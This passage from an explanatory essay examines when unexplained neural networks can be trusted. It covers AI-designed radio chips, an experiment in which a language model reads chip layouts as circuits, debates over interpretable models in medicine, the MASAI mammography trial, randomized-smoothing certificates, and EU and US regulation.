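The results are good by conventional standards. In measurements reported in *Topology-Optimized Nonintuitive Multilayered mm-Wave Power Amplifiers*, amplifiers designed by this type of search reached a peak efficiency of over 30% and an output of more than 53 milliwatts from less than 0.08 square millimetres of chip. These are peak values, whereas Princeton's figures cover a very wide range of frequencies, so the results don't show that this method is better than Princeton's.

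Chenna told Gruet that they could not yet explain why these shapes work. Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, could not explain why the computer's designs were better than his own. Sengupta had admitted much the same, but no network had helped to design the layouts that Chenna and Hashemi were describing.

This is strong evidence that the strangeness comes mainly from searching without human templates. The Princeton work also supports this, since the 2024 network only scored layouts that the genetic algorithm proposed. Such a search rarely produces a tidy layout because tidy layouts are a tiny fraction of the possibilities. In a 13×13 grid with left-right symmetry, for example, only 91 pixels are free to vary, because the rest are mirror images. That allows 2⁹¹ symmetric layouts, or one in every 3 × 10²³ possible layouts. A search that rewards only performance will almost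 never find one unless symmetry improves performance. Chenna and Hashemi imposed symmetry on one of their designs because its two halves had to behave identically.

They also found that repeated searches produced different layouts with almost the same performance, and they suggest using this variation to make chips harder to copy. Some of the detail in any one layout must therefore be accidental, so there may be no reason why a particular pixel is metal.

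There are good reasons to expect unfamiliar designs to perform better too. The International Microwave Symposium's *AI-Enabled End-to-End RF and RFIC Design* (2026), the abstract of a talk on Sengupta's approach, argues that there is no reason to think standard templates are optimal. Engineers chose them partly because people could analyse them. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* describes a parallel in light-based chips, where an optimisation program worked backwards from what the light should do to design three components up to 500 times smaller than earlier ones.

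The two groups differ over how complex a design neural networks can handle. Chenna estimates that simulating enough multilayer designs to train a network would take several decades. That may be true of USC's largest designs, but not of all multilayer designs. Saha and colleagues used a trained diffusion model on multilayer chip structures, and *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) uses one network to draw layouts and another to rank them.

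### When the network does the drawing

A network that generates the layouts itself could add its own biases. Researchers have used GANs to generate layouts for metasurfaces, thin sheets covered with tiny repeated structures that filter or redirect waves. *Radiation Pattern Prediction for Metasurfaces* reviews work in which the generator receives the desired frequency response and produces the shape of one repeated unit. In one system, a convolutional network acted as the simulator and checked the generator's shapes during training.

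A GAN should be less likely than a genetic algorithm to produce unfamiliar shapes. Its discriminator rewards shapes that resemble the training examples, so a generator trained on rings and crosses should tend to draw variations on them. Mode collapse would narrow the range further, a drawback when many different shapes can do the same job. *Dall-EM* cites the greater variety of diffusion models' output as a reason to prefer them to GANs.

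The surrogate models have a similar role in both fields. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Metasurfaces Spanning Multidimensional Light Field Control and Free Space Computing* describes a convolutional network that takes in a unit together with its neighbours, because nearby units affect one another. Older design methods often ignored this interaction because treating each unit separately made the calculation easier.

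### Reading a layout as a circuit

The most promising attempt to explain individual layouts came from Princeton in November 2026. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) note that how these structures work "has received little study". They gave layouts to the language model Claude Opus 5.5 as text, with one symbol for metal and another for an empty tile. Without a calculator or simulator, the model had to describe each layout as an equivalent circuit, a small network of standard components that should behave the same way, and then predict its behaviour from 20 to 100 GHz.

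Engineers want an explanation like an equivalent circuit, which replaces a grid of 324 tiles with a few parts and can be checked by simulating both. For one layout, the model described a ladder of components that lowers the impedance in stages, followed by a coil-like connection to ground. It also labeled some tiles as having no effect because they were unconnected or away from the signal's path.

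The model correctly identified which pieces of metal were connected in all 22 layouts. Zhou and Sengupta measured the error in its predictions on a scale from 0, a perfect answer, to 2, the largest possible error. For eight layouts from a genetic algorithm, the average error was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for giving the same standard value every time. For five layouts filled at random, the average was 0.15, so irregular appearance alone was not the main difficulty.

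Most of the remaining error came from the model placing the features of the designed layouts about 16% too low in frequency. Correcting all eight by the same factor cut the average error from 0.28 to 0.08 over the range where the comparison was possible, though Zhou and Sengupta caution that they chose the factor using the same eight layouts. The model was also poor at estimating the frequency a layout was designed for. It came within 15% for all three 80 GHz designs but for none of the five 40 GHz designs.

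The researchers then gave the model seven designs that failed their specifications. For each one, it could change at most twelve tiles and request five simulations. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. This is a harder test than describing a layout, because a plausible but wrong circuit would often lead to the wrong repair, though five rounds of feedback leave some room for trial and error. The repairs also didn't require the model to explain why the genetic algorithm had arrived at each layout, and with so many layouts that perform almost equally well, there may be little to explain.

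## Grounds for trusting a network that cannot be explained

An engineer can measure an unexplained radio chip before anyone relies on it, but a hospital that uses a network to read scans can't check each answer in advance, because it wouldn't need the network if someone already knew the answers. The hospital has to decide beforehand what would justify relying on the network. When lives or liberty are at stake, some researchers accept only models that people can follow. Others think good evidence of accuracy is enough, just as many drugs are accepted on good evidence that they work.

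### Models that people can follow

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that hospitals and courts should use interpretable models, whose form is restricted so that people can follow how they reach an answer. The usual alternative is to keep the black box and add an explanation afterwards, often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin points out that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, people could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

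An imitation can also match the original model's answers while using different information. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica imitated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce scores that COMPAS may have calculated without it. Saliency maps can fail to explain a network's scores because they barely differ between labels. In one of Rudin's examples, the map for "Siberian husky" marks almost the same parts of a photograph of a dog as the map for "transverse flute".

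People usually defend black boxes on the ground that they are more accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for tables of meaningful data such as ages and arrest records. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules did about as well as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18–20, for people aged 21–23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS uses over 130 items of information, which gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of the entries, the share of forms with at least one error is

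1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 73%

Rudin also gives a reason to expect simple models to often do well. A limited amount of data is seldom enough to identify one best model. If many models predict about equally well, there is a fair chance that a simple one is among them. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that there is one.

Photographs are harder because a single pixel means almost nothing on its own. For these, Rudin recommends a convolutional network with an extra "prototype" layer. During training, this layer picks out patches of the training photographs that are typical of a category, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network compares parts of a new photograph with the stored patches and computes the score as a weighted sum of the similarities. The matching patches therefore show a user part of the actual calculation. Rudin reports that such networks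 are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are built from.

However, the ordinary convolutional layers determine which patches count as similar, and nobody can fully explain how. An adversarial change might make a patch of sky match the sparrow's head, but the user would at least see the strange match and have a reason to doubt the answer.

Rudin proposes a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only make sellers report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. It would be easier to apply, and it would provide figures in place of general claims about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

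### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine often doesn't meet the standard of explanation that critics want to set for networks. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. For half a century they have used lithium to stabilise mood, but it is still uncertain why it works.

Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. London therefore trusts a measured result more than a theory about why it should occur, and warns that patients may die if doctors choose a simpler but less accurate model.

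He sets demanding conditions in return. Regulators should approve a network for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers should test the network on data from varied places and compare it in trials with current practice, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards.

One case tests both positions. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and found that the data made asthma look protective. Hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care had lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthma patients. London replies that the prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that using it for a different decision would be a mistake.

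That is right, but the pattern would have counted as a success in a test on past patients. Caruana's group noticed the problem because the pattern appeared as a readable rule in a simpler model trained on the same data. People can use an interpretable model to find out which further test they need, even if they end up using a more accurate one.

The comparison with drugs is also limited because aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, while a network's answers may depend on the scanner or the hospital, as happened with the pneumonia detectors. And a system helps patients only if doctors use it well, so an accurate network that they distrust and ignore may save fewer lives than a slightly less accurate model that they understand.

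### Do explanations help doctors?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) share Rudin's doubts about explanations added afterwards, but their conclusion is closer to London's. They argue that current methods are unlikely to justify trust in a decision about a particular patient. A heat map may highlight the correct part of a lung, but the doctor still has to guess which feature there affected the network's output, and may assume it was the sign a doctor would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing instead, but still consider explanations useful for developing and auditing systems.

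Boris Babic and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year, but HealthExec quotes them as preferring interpretable models where people need a fair procedure with clear reasons, even if those models are somewhat less accurate.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanations help people keep control of a system in ways that clinical testing alone cannot. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) objects that current ideas of explainability don't serve patients' interests.

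Experiments with doctors support Ghassemi's group more than its opponents. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. Predictions from a good model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when a heat map accompanied them. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The heat maps should have helped clinicians notice the bias, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

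Advice can mislead experts even when it comes without an explanation. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time and very experienced radiologists 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 20% and 46%.

Explanations may increase this over-reliance. Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave members of the public text tasks and found that explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. Jabbour's results don't show this effect in clinicians, since the heat maps did no further harm, but they give little reason to think such maps protect against a bad model.

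### What a test without errors shows

The simplest substitute for an explanation is a test on cases with known answers. Suppose a network reads 3,000 scans without a mistake. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a run would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 5.0%

A network with an error rate of 0.1% would have about a 5% chance of reading 3,000 scans without a mistake, and a higher error rate would make that even less likely. So if a network does read 3,000 scans without a mistake, its error rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The rule of three generalizes this, putting the upper limit after n cases without an error at about 3/n. To lower the limit to one in a million, the network would have to read three million scans without a mistake.

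Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that no one has yet seen. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 60 of the 3,000 scans show a rare kind of tumour, the limit for that kind is 3/60, or 5%, so the network might miss one such tumour in 20 despite its perfect score.

The rule assumes that the developers settled on the network before the test. If they test 20 networks, each with an error rate of 0.1% and with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

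1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The limit also applies only to scans drawn at random from the same source as those tested. Scans from another hospital may differ, and an attacker can choose the inputs most likely to cause a mistake. KataGo plays Go better than any human, yet it lost most of its games against a program trained to exploit it.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and for how long. This matters in cancer screening because a scan that looks clear may contain a tumour that nobody finds until a year later.

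### A randomised trial of a convolutional network

The best evidence so far comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial followed the women for two years after screening. It also measured how well radiologists and the software worked together, which a test on stored images can't measure.

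The software was Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). It uses convolutional networks (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025, *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*). It gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. In MASAI, two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas in the images.

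This should take about 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, which is 45% less work. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the workload fell by 44%.

Early results suggested that the AI-supported readers found more cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without among the first 80,033 women, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the full trial, the AI-supported readers found 29% more cancers. But some cancers grow so slowly that finding them does the patient no good, so the main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round.

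The final results appeared in January 2026. The table combines figures from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) with counts from *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026). Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

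| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI-supported screening would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard screening. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met that limit. ecancer reports that AI reduced these cancers by 12%, but the evidence is too weak to support that claim, because the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of 18%.

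The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Every additional cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, even one that would never have harmed the woman. With as many interval cancers as the other group (93), the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 338/431, or 78.4%. Later screening rounds should show how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm.

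In 2025 Lyth and colleagues estimated the savings from AI by assuming that every extra cancer found at screening meant one fewer interval cancer, which roughly halved the number of interval cancers in their model. The assumption was reasonable, but the trial showed it was wrong. Because the estimated savings came almost entirely from lower treatment costs, they now look optimistic.

MASAI is still good evidence that this system is safe when used in this way. Every mammogram had at least one human reader, so the trial does not support letting the network work alone. The trial took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine and one AI system. The radiologists had moderate to high experience, and Dratsch's results are a reason to worry about less experienced ones. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening. At Linköping University Hospital, two radiologists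 read every examination that scores 8 or more, which is a more cautious rule than the trial's.

### Guarantees for a single image

A certificate guarantees mathematically that no change below a stated size will alter a network's answer for one image, whereas a trial measures results across many patients. In 2019, methods that computed certificates from a network's weights could not handle networks large enough for ImageNet. Randomised smoothing could, because it requires no knowledge of what happens inside the network. Other researchers had already proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees for it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows exactly how large a change it can guarantee against.

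The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and has the network label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the second most common. The answer then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

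R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to individual pixel values. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. For 0.9 the position is 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, and for 0.1 it is 1.28 below. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

A case with two categories shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies get the label "dog". The proof shows that the worst possible network has a flat boundary between "dog" and "not dog", at right angles to the attacker's change and 1.28σ, or 0.64, from the image. A change of 0.64 in that direction moves the image onto the boundary, where half the noisy copies get each label, so "dog" keeps its majority under any smaller change.

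The program can only estimate these probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. If 3,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then by the rule of three, pA is above 99.9% with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of 1.55.

These radii are small for a whole photograph. A radius of 1 covers a change of 255 brightness steps to one pixel, or of 8 steps to 1,000 pixels. But a colour image of 224×224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and changing each of them by a single step adds up to a distance of √150,528/255 = 1.52. A certificate with a radius of 0.64 therefore doesn't cover some changes that nobody could see.

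Adding noise also makes the network less accurate. Cohen and colleagues give these figures for ImageNet:

| Certified radius | Noise (σ) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A certificate guarantees only that the network's answer is stable under small changes to pixel values, which protects against one kind of attack. A pneumonia detector that relies on a hospital's marker could still get a certificate for a wrong diagnosis. The certificate also wouldn't normally cover a rotated picture or one from a different scanner, because these can change many pixel values by large amounts.

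### What the law asks for

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, one reason for the European Union's AI Act is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so they cannot easily tell whether it treated someone unfairly. The Act sets extra duties for high-risk systems. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, confirms that these include AI medical devices, which must also meet the EU's existing rules for such devices. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reports that in December 2025 the Commission had proposed applying the Act to these devices only to a limited extent.

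Most of these duties do not apply yet. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses, including some in employment and education, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Until then, a company that sells a mammography network in the EU mainly has to satisfy the medical device rules, which require clinical evidence of safety and performance.

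The postponed duties also concern performance more than explanation. A high-risk system must be suitably accurate and robust, including against adversarial examples, and people must be able to oversee it. Users must be able to interpret its output and use it properly, but the Act does not require anyone to understand the features inside the network.

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. The right covers high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, but not devices that read mammograms. EU data protection law also restricts decisions made entirely by computer. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether an explanation under that law had to be accurate. The EU's Court of Justice partly answered this in 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated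 credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

The United States has no general federal law that requires AI systems to explain themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates software that reads medical images, usually clears it after the maker shows that it is as safe and effective as a similar product already on sale. The FDA has cleared Transpara. A 2016 law exempts some advice software from these rules if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but not software that analyses medical images. But US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, whatever method they used.

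The law in both places therefore mostly requires the maker of a scan reader to provide evidence and a lender to give reasons. This division is sensible because a patient chiefly needs the diagnosis to be right, while someone refused credit needs to know the reasons to challenge them.

### A measured chip and the next patient

Whether people need to trust a network also depends on what they do with its output. Engineers can measure a radio chip that a network helped design and rely on those measurements, even if the network's predictions about the layout were wrong. Go players can study a surprising move without trusting the program that suggested it.

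A mammography network's past results support its next answer only as long as new images resemble the old ones, and images can change when a hospital replaces its scanners. The software changes too. The MASAI trial tested version 1.7.0, and a retrained version is strictly a different network. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes in advance if the maker sets out how it will test them.

Hospitals therefore need to keep checking, as MASAI's lead researcher, Kristina Lång, urged when the final results came out. Counting missed cancers is a slow way to check. A hospital that screens 10,000 women in a year should expect about 16 interval cancers at MASAI's rate, but chance alone will often raise or lower that number by four. Staff could easily overlook a 20% increase, which would add only three cancers, and they would have to wait up to two years for the complete count.

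The risk scores give a faster warning. About 100 of every 1,000 examinations should score 10, though that count typically varies by nine or ten through chance. If a new scanner pushes the count to 150, staff can see within days that something has changed. This check will miss a fault that gives high scores to the wrong women without changing the total. It also doesn't reveal the cause of a change. To find the cause, someone would have to vary one suspected difference at a time, as DeGrave's group did when it swapped the markers on chest X-rays.
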